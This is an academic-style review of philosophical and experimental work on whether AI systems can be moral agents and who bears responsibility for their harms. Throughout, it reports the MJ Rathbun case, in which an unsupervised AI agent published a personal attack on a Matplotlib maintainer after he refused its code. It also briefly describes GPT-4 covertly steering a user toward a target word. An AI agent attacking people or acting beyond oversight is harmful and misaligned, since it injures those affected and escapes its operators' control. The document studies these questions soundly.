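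She uses yeast to show how easily an observer can misjudge what helps a group. Yeast cells release enzymes that digest food outside the cell. Making the enzymes takes energy, and neighbouring cells can eat the digested food too. One strain makes too much enzyme, and another makes too little and lives partly off its neighbours. MacLean and colleagues showed in 2010 that the population can do best with both strains, even though the second looks like a burden.

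The explanation is that the food supply changes faster than either strain can evolve. Suppose each generous cell makes 10 units of enzyme, each free rider makes 2, and a fraction $p$ of the cells are generous. The average output per cell is then

$$10p + 2(1-p).$$

If the best average for the current food supply is 6 units, half the cells should be generous. If the best average drops to 4, only a quarter should be. Neither strain ever makes the right amount, but cells are born and die quickly enough for the mixture to adjust as the food supply changes.

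Bryson suggests that people may regulate their contributions in a similar way. We call people good when they give a lot to common projects, which earns them status, and self-interest ensures that plenty of others give less. A country may need more people to serve it during a war, but may gain more in peacetime from people who build their own businesses. If moral praise and blame help a society regulate itself this way, extending them to machines could change how well the regulation works.

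A society can also maintain itself by terrible means. The court that hanged Celia helped preserve a slave society, so by this definition its conduct was part of that society's ethics. Bryson accepts results of this kind. She would compare societies by a stated measure, such as how equal their members are, rather than simply call one more ethical. Her recommendations assume that a moral system should be coherent and that new norms should disturb existing ones as little as possible. The second assumption is a doubtful guide, because abolishing slavery greatly disturbed existing norms.

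Bryson gives three conditions for a moral action:

1. The situation allows the agent more than one possible act.
2. A society considers at least one of these acts more socially beneficial than the others.
3. The agent can recognise which act the society approves of, and can act on this information.

A dog that has learned to stay off the sofa can meet these conditions, particularly if it acts as though it expects a scolding when it climbs up anyway. Nonhuman primates can too. They punish group members who are too brutal to a subordinate or who don't call out when they find food. When Bryson once broke a capuchin monkey norm that whoever possesses a thing owns it, the whole colony barked at her, including monkeys that had only heard the commotion.

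Machines can also meet the conditions, since engineers can program or train them to recognise what people approve of and act on it. But Bryson uses the term "moral agent" more narrowly than most writers, only for a being that a society holds responsible. By her definition, a dog can do wrong by biting someone, although its owner is held responsible.

Bryson assigns responsibility for a robot to its makers and owners because people decide whether to build it and how. Blaming the robot for doing what they designed it to do would mean disowning their design. Someone with only partial control is still responsible for losing it. A man whose dog or car kills a child hasn't committed murder, but he may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter. She doesn't think machine learning changes this, because designers understand the general principles by which a system learns and have a duty to watch for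 unexpected effects.

She also wrote that we have "perfect control" over when and how a robot is created. In the case of MJ Rathbun, some people trained the language models, others wrote OpenClaw, the operator set the agent running, and the agent could edit its own instructions. None of these people had anything close to perfect control. The dog owner's case shows that they could still be responsible, but we would have to show that somebody was negligent.

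Bryson's conclusion also depends on how a society would fare if it made machines responsible. As children grow up, they demand more responsibility, and refusing them causes more problems while agreeing becomes safer. A product, by contrast, usually reaches its buyer finished, so nobody gets the chance to extend trust gradually. But if a machine did earn trust over many years, and a society kept better order by holding it responsible, Bryson's theory would give us a reason to do so.

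### Moral roles without agency

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) responded to philosophers who extended moral agency much further than Floridi and Sanders had. The French sociologist Bruno Latour had argued in 1992 that a police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the rule that cars must go slowly. He regarded morality as the product of networks of people and things. On this view, if a warning light gets a driver to fasten her seat belt, the driver, the car, its engineers and the police have together produced her good behaviour, and saying that she did it only emphasises one part of the network.

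Brey judges a concept by what it helps us notice and what it hides. Latour's concept helps us notice that a street's layout can make people behave better. But it hides the fact that we can argue with a police officer, while we can change a speed bump only by rebuilding or removing it. It also blurs the difference between explaining something by its function and explaining it by someone's intention. A speed bump has the function of slowing cars, but only the planners who installed it intended to slow them.

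Brey proposes replacing Latour's view with structural ethics, the study of how arrangements of people and things produce good or bad results, and of how to improve them. It would exist alongside the ordinary ethics of individual choices. A moral factor, in Brey's terms, is anything in the arrangement that influences a moral outcome or someone's moral conduct. A factor is positive if it helps uphold a principle and negative if it works against it. It is intentional if someone meant it to have that effect, and otherwise accidental. If the principle is safe driving, a speed bump is positive and intentional, a pothole that happens to slow traffic is positive and accidental, and oil that someone pours on the road to cause crashes is negative and intentional.

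Anyone who wants to protect privacy around a security camera should therefore examine its software, how its operators behave, which rules they follow, and who can enter the room with the screens. In Brey's account, people are also moral factors, but only people bear responsibility. He expects some future systems to weigh moral considerations and explain their decisions. He would call these quasi-moral agents, because he thinks they would probably still lack free will and the capacity to feel praise or blame.

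Brey's contrast between rebuilding a thing and arguing with a person has since become less clear. MJ Rathbun's operator shaped the software partly by writing sentences, such as the rule in SOUL.md against being an asshole. That rule would be a moral appeal if said to a person, and here it was also a design decision, though evidently an ineffective one.

### The politics behind a model's conduct

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, criticises researchers who test language models with moral dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent a deadly explosion, and compare the answers with people's. She thinks these tests assume a mechanistic view of agency. She takes her definition of this view from Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), in which an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how they should be, and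 acts when the two don't match. She accepts that a capable language model may be an agent in this sense.

To be responsible, an agent must also control which option it takes, as in List's argument about AI and companies. Dai doubted that language models had this control, because a model can generate the sentence "action A is better than action B" without doing A. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. If MJ Rathbun acted without direction, it published the post as well as writing it. Dai's point about scale is still sound. Even if a model were responsible for each text it generated, many harms are patterns across a great many texts, and the model doesn't control those patterns.

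She contrasts this with a volitional view taken from the philosopher Charles Taylor. On this view, a person's purposes are her own, and she can refuse to do something cowardly because she wants to be courageous, not only because she prefers the result. Taylor's counterexample is a computer that calculates a payroll. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the computer would be calculating pi. Dai concludes that AI isn't an agent on this view, partly on the grounds that a purpose given by people can't become the machine's own. That claim was also the weak point in Johnson's argument from design.

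Dai therefore proposes treating a model's conduct as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims contend over what to do. Companies often train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Each person makes a single judgment, but training turns many such judgments into something like a law for every user. A man might prefer blunt medical advice for himself without wanting every frightened patient to get it, and nobody asks him about the general rule.

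In an election, by contrast, voters on the losing side may still have agreed to decide by majority vote. So Dai would ask whether people had an ongoing say in how a model should behave, and whether the procedure was likely to produce good decisions. She also recommends judging a system by the standards of its job, just as we hold a negligent doctor to account for breaking the rules of medicine, whatever we think of his character.

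From this we learn whom to argue with about a model's behaviour, but not whether the model is an agent. A school's curriculum also results from political decisions and shapes what its pupils go on to do, but we don't conclude that the pupils are only an outcome of politics.

### Public offices and delegated authority

Suppose a benefits office uses a program to recommend which claims to refuse. An applicant whose claim is refused by mistake should be able to trace responsibility from the clerk to a manager, and eventually to an elected minister. If everyone in the office thinks the program decided, she can't trace it past the program. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this an ethics sink, a responsibility gap that stays hidden because people have attributed moral agency to the wrong thing.

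They don't regard the program as a mere tool either. A hammer has a fixed purpose and does nothing until someone picks it up, while newer AI systems serve many purposes and can act through other software. But an office relies on officials who care about promotion and punishment, and anyone who runs a program can simply alter how it responds to either. Schmitz and Bryson therefore compare AI to an office's procedures and records, which extend what its staff can do without deciding its aims. They give three rules for using it:

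1. Keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI affects.
2. Make sure that people can check whether the system's output is correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it doesn't prevent the office from faithfully carrying out the law or from providing long-term stability.

The first rule requires more than naming a person who answers for a decision. That person must also have had some freedom to make it differently. Otherwise she becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she couldn't control.

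The third rule depends on the observation that norms survive because officials have different moral outlooks, which correct one another. One clerk notices hardship that her colleague would miss, and another refuses an order or reports it to the press. If every office used the same program, a bad instruction might meet no resistance anywhere. Replacing a hundred clerks with one program removes a hundred separate chances for somebody to object, which supports the charge of misdescription better than anything about the program's inner life does.

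The second rule is harder to follow than Schmitz and Bryson suggest. In their example, a program marks the points where two documents disagree, and an official can check those points without knowing how the program works. But to find any points that the program missed, she has to read both documents, which is the work it was supposed to save. Schmitz and Bryson recognise that people tend to trust automated output too much. An office could therefore have somebody to blame for every decision even if nobody had really checked any of them.

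*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2026) extends this argument beyond public offices. Radanliev says an artificial system has delegated agency when people authorise it to act for particular purposes and within limits, whereas moral agency also requires intention, an understanding of norms and accountability. He finds the same pattern in old stories such as the Golem's, a clay protector in Jewish folklore that people could override. Many writers say responsibility gaps arise because nobody understands or controls a learning system well enough. Radanliev traces this to how people delegated authority, because they divided the system's design, training and use among many parties without making clear who answers for what.

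Radanliev also distinguishes where responsibility lies from whether anyone can enforce it. The distinction helps because a victim may be unable to find the operator, or may find them in a country whose courts won't act, and neither fact suggests that the software is responsible. But his claim that responsibility always lies with people isn't independent evidence that the software isn't responsible, because his argument holds that moral agency requires consciousness and assumes that current systems lack it. Anyone who rejects the standard view can therefore reject his conclusion. Also, if twenty engineers each take reasonable care and the system still does harm, it isn't obvious that any of them deserves blame.

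### Saying that the agent did it

In the Undark opinion article *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), a bioethicist writing about the Matplotlib case warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people will escape blame by saying that the agent did it. MJ Rathbun's operator gave Shambaugh much the same account. According to an article on AIhub, people can also deflect responsibility by describing a system's functional independence as moral agency.

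The excuse "the agent did it" works only if nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does. But a gang leader who trains a boy to steal can be responsible for the boy's thefts. Similarly, the law may require an employer to pay when a courier carelessly knocks down a pedestrian while making deliveries. People might still accept the excuse from a machine's operator.

The bioethicist proposes "authorised agency" instead of personhood. Each agent would have written limits on what it may do, to whom and with what data. Permission to use email would be too vague, but permission to send appointment reminders to a clinic's own patients might be specific enough. A publicly named person would answer for the agent, even if it exceeded its limits, and would have an absolute right to stop it. Records would connect each of its acts to that person. If MJ Rathbun's operator had followed these rules,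 people would have known who the operator was on the first day.

According to Truthdig, American states are writing legislation to prohibit AI personhood. Under such a law, software couldn't be the legal party that has to pay. A company could still argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its software did, unless the legislature separately excluded that defence.

The European Parliament's suggestion of "electronic persons" never gained momentum. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects*, report that by October 2020 the Parliament seemed to rule out treating AI systems as legal subjects. According to lecture slides from HPI (2026), a German institute, the European Union's revised directive on defective products covers software. The slides also say that a proposed directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI through someone's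 fault, was withdrawn in October 2025. They note that the product rules don't cover harm without a defect. The attack on Shambaugh might be such a case, since software that can publish blog posts isn't defective merely because it publishes a cruel one.

Bertolini and Episcopo think the Parliament went too far. The law can treat something as a subject because of what it is or because doing so is useful. They find nothing about current AI systems that requires legal personhood, but think a narrow form might sometimes be useful, as it is for companies. A trading program could, for instance, hold a fund to compensate people it harmed, which would imply nothing about its moral status. Similarly, a law against AI personhood can block one way of avoiding liability, but it can't settle whether a machine can do wrong.

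### Companies and states as agents

Most of these writers try to trace all responsibility to individual human beings, but people already treat companies and states as agents. They say that a company broke its promise, or that a state should apologise for a massacre even though every official who ordered it is dead. If social life already includes agents that aren't individual human beings, adding another can't by itself misdescribe it.

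In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility doesn't reduce to that of their members. A voting puzzle like those List and Pettit use shows how a group's judgment can differ from its members'. Suppose three directors must decide whether to sell a heater. They agree to sell it only if the material is safe and the instructions are clear.

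| Director | Is the material safe? | Are the instructions clear? | Should we sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two reasons and follows the results, the company sells the heater, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Suppose the heater then burns a child. Each director can say they voted honestly, yet we may still think the company did wrong. List argues that recognising such groups as responsible can avoid some responsibility gaps, where the faults of individuals don't fully account for the harm. Still, the directors chose to vote in this way, and that choice may have been careless.

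List compared AI systems with groups in 2021. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply, reports that he would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers had designed it to be moral or someone had agreed to take over the liability. The reply argues that requiring moral design is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer liability fills the gap only if we have a separate justification for holding the group responsible.

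The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI notes in its workshop announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, that some regard group agency as a kind of artificial agency, because people create and shape companies. If companies are agents, machines can't be denied agency merely because people made them.

But a company, unlike an electronic person that no people run, has employees who can understand a victim's complaint and argue for a different policy. A program can run unsupervised for days, which makes it more independent of people than a company is but also harder to hold to account. Bryson can therefore accept that companies are agents and still object to treating machines as agents too, because she wants there to be people who can answer for what happens.

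Some also question whether group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains cooperation by how individuals evolved to coordinate their intentions. If a company's intention is only the coordinated intentions of its staff, the company is no precedent for an agent without people in it. The heater case challenges the simplest version of this view, because most of the directors didn't intend to sell. A defender could answer that they did intend to follow the vote.

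### Two descriptions of the Matplotlib case

We can describe the attack on Shambaugh as the result of an arrangement of people and software. In the table, we use Brey's terms and take the principle to be that nobody should attack a maintainer personally for refusing code. We assume that the operator told the truth.

| Moral factor | Effect | Intended to have this effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to stand down when right | Negative | Probably not |
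| Rule against being an asshole | Positive, but too weak | Apparently |
| Software able to publish without approval | Negative | No |
| Operator rarely checking what it did | Negative | No |

This description suggests several remedies the operator could have used, such as requiring approval before each post or removing the instruction about standing down. Dai's approach adds a dispute over whom an open-source project is for, which the table leaves out. The maintainers wanted to keep easy tasks for beginners, while the operator wanted software to fix bugs. The software entered the project without the operator having to argue for that policy.

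This description doesn't explain why the software attacked Shambaugh instead of politely asking him to reconsider, since the same instructions and lack of supervision could have led to either. Most likely, no human chose to search his record of contributions or to present it as evidence of hypocrisy. A maintainer who wanted to predict the software's next post would probably do better to ask what it was trying to achieve than to study how open-source projects are organised.

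We can explain the choice of target in one sentence by saying that MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh because he had refused its code. But this explanation leaves out the person who started the software and barely supervised it, the companies whose models it used, and the maintainers' reason for the refusal. It may also lead us to choose a poor remedy, such as persuading this agent to apologise, which does little to protect the next maintainer if the operator can start another agent the same afternoon.

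People combine both kinds of description when they talk about companies. After a ferry sinks, we can say the company neglected safety and also ask which manager ignored the warnings. In the Matplotlib case, we can say the software attacked Shambaugh and still ask why its operator let it publish unsupervised. The operator could answer that question but has chosen to remain anonymous.

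## How people judge artificial agents: experiments, 2015 to 2026

Psychologists can test whether people who blame a machine still ask what its operator did. They usually write a short story and vary one detail, such as whether a man or a robot causes the harm. Participants rate how wrong the act was or how much blame the agent deserves. Several arguments about social standing depend on the results. Coeckelbergh thinks people credit robots with agency because of how they appear, and Danaher fears that people will want to punish machines that nobody can meaningfully punish.

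Such experiments can show how a practice works and whose interests it serves, but not whether its participants are right. A survey of a seventeenth-century village might have found that most people blamed a sick cow on a neighbour's curse. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, accept that people may be mistaken when they blame machines, but reply that if the habit spreads it will gain moral and legal significance, because public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion certainly decides who gets blamed, but people can lose their good name over something they didn't do, as the neighbour could have.

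### Whether a robot should sacrifice one person for several

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published what they called the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. They ran two online experiments with 316 people in total, using a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A runaway train will kill four miners unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Some participants read that a repairman stood at the switch, and others read that a repair robot did.

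Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice one miner to save the others, and blamed it more than the man if it didn't. Most thought the man was permitted to switch the train, yet they blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing. Perhaps people excuse a man who can't bring himself to kill someone, and assume that a robot feels no such horror.

Later experiments make it doubtful that people simply want robots to be utilitarian. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* used both the trolley problem and the footbridge variant, in which the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a man in front of it. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants in the third experiment found the AI's action in the trolley case less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's, but made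 no such distinction in the footbridge case. The trolley result is roughly the opposite of Malle's.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people about an accident in which the agent has to rescue somebody. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, although a utilitarian who only counted lives would have saved the two.

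In some dilemmas, people don't hold robots to the rules they apply to humans. This is some evidence against the charge of egoism, since people who took themselves as the measure of every agent would probably apply the same rules to both. The differences aren't yet stable enough to describe a separate morality for machines.

### Knowledge, desire and blame

Stuart and Kneer studied what people think goes on in an agent's mind. They analysed answers from 513 Americans, each of whom read one version of a story about Jarvis. Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". In half the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The outcome also varied. In half the versions, a dry season left many people seriously ill, and in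 the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants rated wrongness, blame, knowledge and desire from 1 to 7. Their judgments of blame and wrongness depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on which type of agent Jarvis was. By the usual statistical measure, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame and the type of agent for about 4%. For wrongness, knowledge accounted for about 19% and the type of agent for almost none. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in most versions.

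Participants also ascribed knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the employee. To check whether they meant this only loosely, Stuart and Kneer offered four wordings on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants did not prefer the weaker wordings for the robot, as they should have if they had meant "knew" as a metaphor.

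This is good evidence against the idea that people always speak metaphorically about machines. But the story stated that the robot knew, so participants who agreed were partly showing that they had read it. The answers about desire are more revealing because the story left desire open. Average agreement that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water was below the midpoint in every version, and the type of agent made no significant difference. Stuart and Kneer also asked whether Jarvis had polluted the water intentionally, but they left that question out of their summary of the results.

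Stuart and Kneer were most surprised by how people judged a robot that knew about the pollution. Participants blamed it less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, although people usually blame a human more when things turn out badly. They suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people look for a human who is really responsible. That would count against the fear that people will blame the machine and look no further. However, the effect was only just significant ($p = .047$, against a conventional threshold of .05), so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it is real, it is a problem for Gogoshin's proposal that robots should learn from people's disapproval, because a robot trained this way would be corrected less strongly when harm occurred than when it didn't.

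The wording of a story can change people's judgments. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants at first rated a human as more responsible, and as acting more intentionally, when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed words about mental states from the stories and clarified the question about responsibility, participants ascribed more intention and praise to both robots and humans for good consequences than for bad ones.

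Explaining how a machine works can make people see more of a mind in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* describes a study by Shank and DeSanti about seven real incidents, including software that rejected passport photos of Asian people because it registered their eyes as closed. Participants ascribed moderate awareness and responsibility to the AI. Those who received a little information about the algorithm saw more of a mind in it, and therefore more intention. Sullins's test, by contrast, assumes that a detailed explanation will make talk of intentions unnecessary, as it may for an engineer.

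People can also hold something responsible while calling it a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared an AI-powered car warning system with a mechanical one. Participants regarded both as mere tools, but judged that only the AI system shared responsibility with the driver. The label "AI" seems to make people more willing to blame a system, even if they would deny that it is an agent.

People apply some meanings of "responsible" to machines more readily than others. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments, each with 200 people, on eight notions of responsibility in bail decisions. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human and considered it equally a cause of the outcome. But they gave the human more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and future, such as having duties in the role. They still expected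 both to justify their decisions.

These studies support Coeckelbergh's description of what people do, though the results are less uniform than his theory suggests. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) concludes from earlier research that it is unclear whether people hold AIs more or less responsible than humans. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes an experiment by Monroe and colleagues in which participants blamed an advanced robot less than a normal human, though the robot's blame rating was still close to the middle of the scale. The same review reports that people put AI at the edge of the circle of beings they can wrong, further out than apple trees. So, like Tollon and Powers, ordinary people seem able to think of something as an agent without thinking of it as a patient.

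### The wish to punish machines

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked whether people want to punish a machine as well as blame it. Their main study had 3,315 American participants, and they repeated it with a representative sample of 244. Each participant read a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human committed a harmful act in medicine or war, either under supervision or completely autonomously. Participants then gave ratings on a four-point scale from 0 to 3.

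| Average rating | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of the act | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish machines that they thought were barely aware of what they had done. On average, they doubted that punishment would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2) or deter the machine (−0.75). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation, and giving them physical independence (−0.55). They were more hopeful that a machine could learn from what it had done wrong (0.55).

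Lima and colleagues suggest that people may therefore want punishment mainly to reform the machine, but their own figures don't fit this well. Participants who expected punishment to reform the machine were no more likely to want it than others (a correlation of −0.02), whereas those who expected deterrence (0.34) or retribution (0.28) were. Participants also disagreed more than is clear from the averages, since a significant number wanted no punishment at all.

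This study bears on the charge of misdescription. Someone who wants to punish a robot but won't let it own anything or move about freely isn't treating it as a full participant in social life. Participants also held the people and companies connected with the machine responsible, all to a similar degree.

Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, review this research and find very little of it. They warn of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes a developer or deletes a program, but the victims still feel that nobody has been properly punished for the harm. They mention an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the program would get less, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. People may therefore punish a program even when they wouldn't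 defend doing so on reflection.

It is also hard to decide what would count as punishing an artificial agent. In one study that Ungless and colleagues discuss, participants judged whether an engineer should be "punished", a company "punished financially" and a self-driving car "destroyed", as though these were equivalent. Deleting a program might satisfy nobody if people don't think deletion harms it.

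Ungless and colleagues think researchers should acknowledge people's wish to punish AI and perhaps even help them act on it. Understanding what victims want seems clearly useful, but staging a punishment for them is more questionable, because their comfort might depend on falsely believing that the machine has suffered.

### One's own wrongs and other people's

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that blaming machines can be self-serving. It reports that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions involving AI, but not for other people's. Its three studies had 1,259 participants in total and used only imagined situations.

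In the first study, 391 Americans imagined that a Tesla hit a pedestrian after its owner, either themselves or a stranger called Alex, had chosen its "Assertive" driving mode. Participants rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, on a scale from −50 to 50. They gave themselves −32.6 on average and Alex −36.0, a small difference given that individual answers varied by about 20 points. They also rated the car's agency, for example how well it could feel what was happening around it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The car scored 3.9 when it was their own and 3.5 when it was Alex's.

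Dong and Bocian used perceived agency as a proxy for responsibility and didn't ask participants how responsible the car was. The paper's subtitle overstates the contrast, since participants attributed nearly as much agency to Alex's car as to their own car.

The second study, which had 587 participants, gives clearer results. Participants imagined that they or a stranger called Riley had $10 to share with an anonymous partner. Before deciding, the person with the money consulted Delphi, a real AI system that gives moral verdicts. In the selfish version, that person kept $8 and gave away $2. Participants read one story in which Delphi had called this split unethical and another in which it had called it ethical.

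| Who kept $8 | Delphi called it unethical | Delphi called it ethical | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | −18.2 | −11.6 | 6.6 points milder |
| Riley | −12.9 | −20.8 | 7.9 points harsher |

When Delphi approved, participants judged themselves 9.2 points more mildly than they judged Riley. When it disapproved, they judged themselves more harshly than they judged Riley. Dong and Bocian infer that people excuse themselves when they can transfer some responsibility to the AI.

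That would explain why Delphi's approval made people judge themselves more leniently, but not why it made them judge Riley more harshly. If the approval had shifted responsibility to the machine, people should have judged Riley more leniently too, or at least no more harshly. Perhaps participants saw their own reliance on Delphi as an honest mistake but suspected Riley of looking for an excuse. This would still be self-serving, but the bias would concern people's motives and might have little to do with their views of the AI. Dong and Bocian recommend a comparison with a human adviser, which would help to separate the two explanations.

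The third study had 281 participants, who judged a man called Thomas or a woman called Julia for the same selfish split. When Delphi had approved the split, they gave someone of their own gender an average of −0.5 and someone of the other gender −7.6. Without Delphi, the averages were −9.9 for their own gender and −8.6 for the other, so the favouritism appeared only when an AI could share the blame. Some caution is needed because the paper's test statistics don't all fit its averages. In this study, for example, the paper reports the significant coefficient for the comparison without AI, where the averages hardly differ.

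*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) compares AI and human advisers, though only for judgments of other people. Participants decided how much to punish people who had behaved selfishly after advice from an AI or a human. They punished both groups about equally. When people had followed the advice, participants assigned more responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers. The researchers call the responsibility results exploratory. If they hold up, onlookers are less willing to accept advice from an AI as an excuse than advice from a human.

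Of the three claims in the charge of egoism, these findings come closest to the one about motives. They suggest that people see a machine as more of an agent when that suits them. If so, someone in the position of MJ Rathbun's operator might sincerely come to believe that the software acted alone. The findings don't show that anyone builds machines out of vanity, or that a moral machine would need selfish desires.

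Such a bias may be correctable. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, studied the general tendency to think better of wrongdoers whose acts benefit us. Teaching 668 participants about this bias eliminated its effect on their judgments. Holding people accountable for their judgments made no difference in three further studies with 2,239 participants. Whether the same lesson would help people judge their own use of AI remains to be tested.

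### Whether blaming the machine excuses the people

Part of the charge of misdescription is that people who blame a machine will blame its makers and users less. Many questionnaires can't test this prediction well, because they let participants give every party the highest blame rating, such as 3 out of 3 for both the robot and its manufacturer. In a courtroom or a newspaper report, by contrast, more attention to one party often means less attention to another.

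In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found some support for the prediction. In their first two studies, participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third, more blame for the human meant less for the machine, and vice versa.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found in three studies that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a humanlike mind. Joo warns that others could exploit this by scapegoating an AI. A company could give its software a name and a friendly voice for ordinary commercial reasons, then also shift some of the blame to it when something went wrong. The finding lends some support to the complaint that people use themselves as the standard for judging other agents. But Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a company, which has no face or voice, about as much as they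 blamed a man.

In the experiment on punishment by Lima and colleagues, participants held a supervisor less responsible when the story described the machine as completely autonomous than when it described it as supervised. But they held other associated parties, such as the manufacturer, more responsible. This is a more limited danger than Johnson feared, since the description did not reduce everyone's responsibility, but it is the one that matters if the supervisor is the only person who could have stopped the harm.

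### Rating a language model's moral judgments

In most of these experiments, participants knew the machine only from a few sentences in a story. Aharoni and colleagues instead showed people text written by a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. In their modified moral Turing test, 299 American adults read pairs of explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by a person and one by GPT-4. Participants didn't know that a computer had written any of the explanations, and they rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed.

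The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them which one. Participants identified it more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative version of the test but failed the version in which it must go undetected. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's explanations partly because they seemed better than the human ones. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser had expected that a machine would be recognizable for this reason.

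*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that language models are more persuasive than humans about morality. But the experiment did not measure whether participants changed their minds, and someone can admire an explanation without being persuaded by it. GPT-4 also only had to explain, so participants who called the author trustworthy were judging a paragraph. They might have answered differently after watching the same model run an account for 59 hours.

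## Language models and autonomous agents as candidates, 2023 to 2026

Language models, and the agents people build from them, are harder to dismiss as moral agents than thermostats and cash machines, which plainly lack most of what the standard view requires. They can explain why an act is wrong, work on a task for days, and find ways of completing it that nobody suggested. An agent that acts for a reason usually intends to bring something about, so some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test machines for it.

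### A test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from the idea that we can find out why someone does something by asking whether she would still do it if the result were going to happen anyway. For example, Alice would stop watering her plants if she knew that they would grow just as well without her, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

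In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To add some numbers, suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the fire costs him 4, and he doesn't care about the car.

| What Bob does | What would happen anyway | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Burns the garage | Nothing | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Leaves it alone | Nothing | 0 |
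| Leaves it alone | He gets the payout | 10 |
| Leaves it alone | Something else destroys the car | 0 |

If Bob were sure to get the payout anyway, he would be better off not burning the garage, so he intends to collect the payout. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

More generally, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, and let $\hat\pi$ be another policy it could have followed. $U$ is how good the result is for the agent, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average it expects, given its own beliefs. The agent intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if, for some $\hat\pi$,

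$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. The last condition excludes side effects. Fixing both the payout and the loss of the car would satisfy the inequality too, but the payout is enough by itself. The full version also takes account of circumstances. A spy who sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield doesn't intend the cases where a submarine misses the signal and goes there by chance.

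Researchers usually can't read a trained system's beliefs and values directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does when an observer fixes that outcome. They prove that their two definitions agree if the system always maximises its expected utility, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

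This test was tried on GPT-4. The model was instructed to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and, as a means to that, "monkey", but not "apple".

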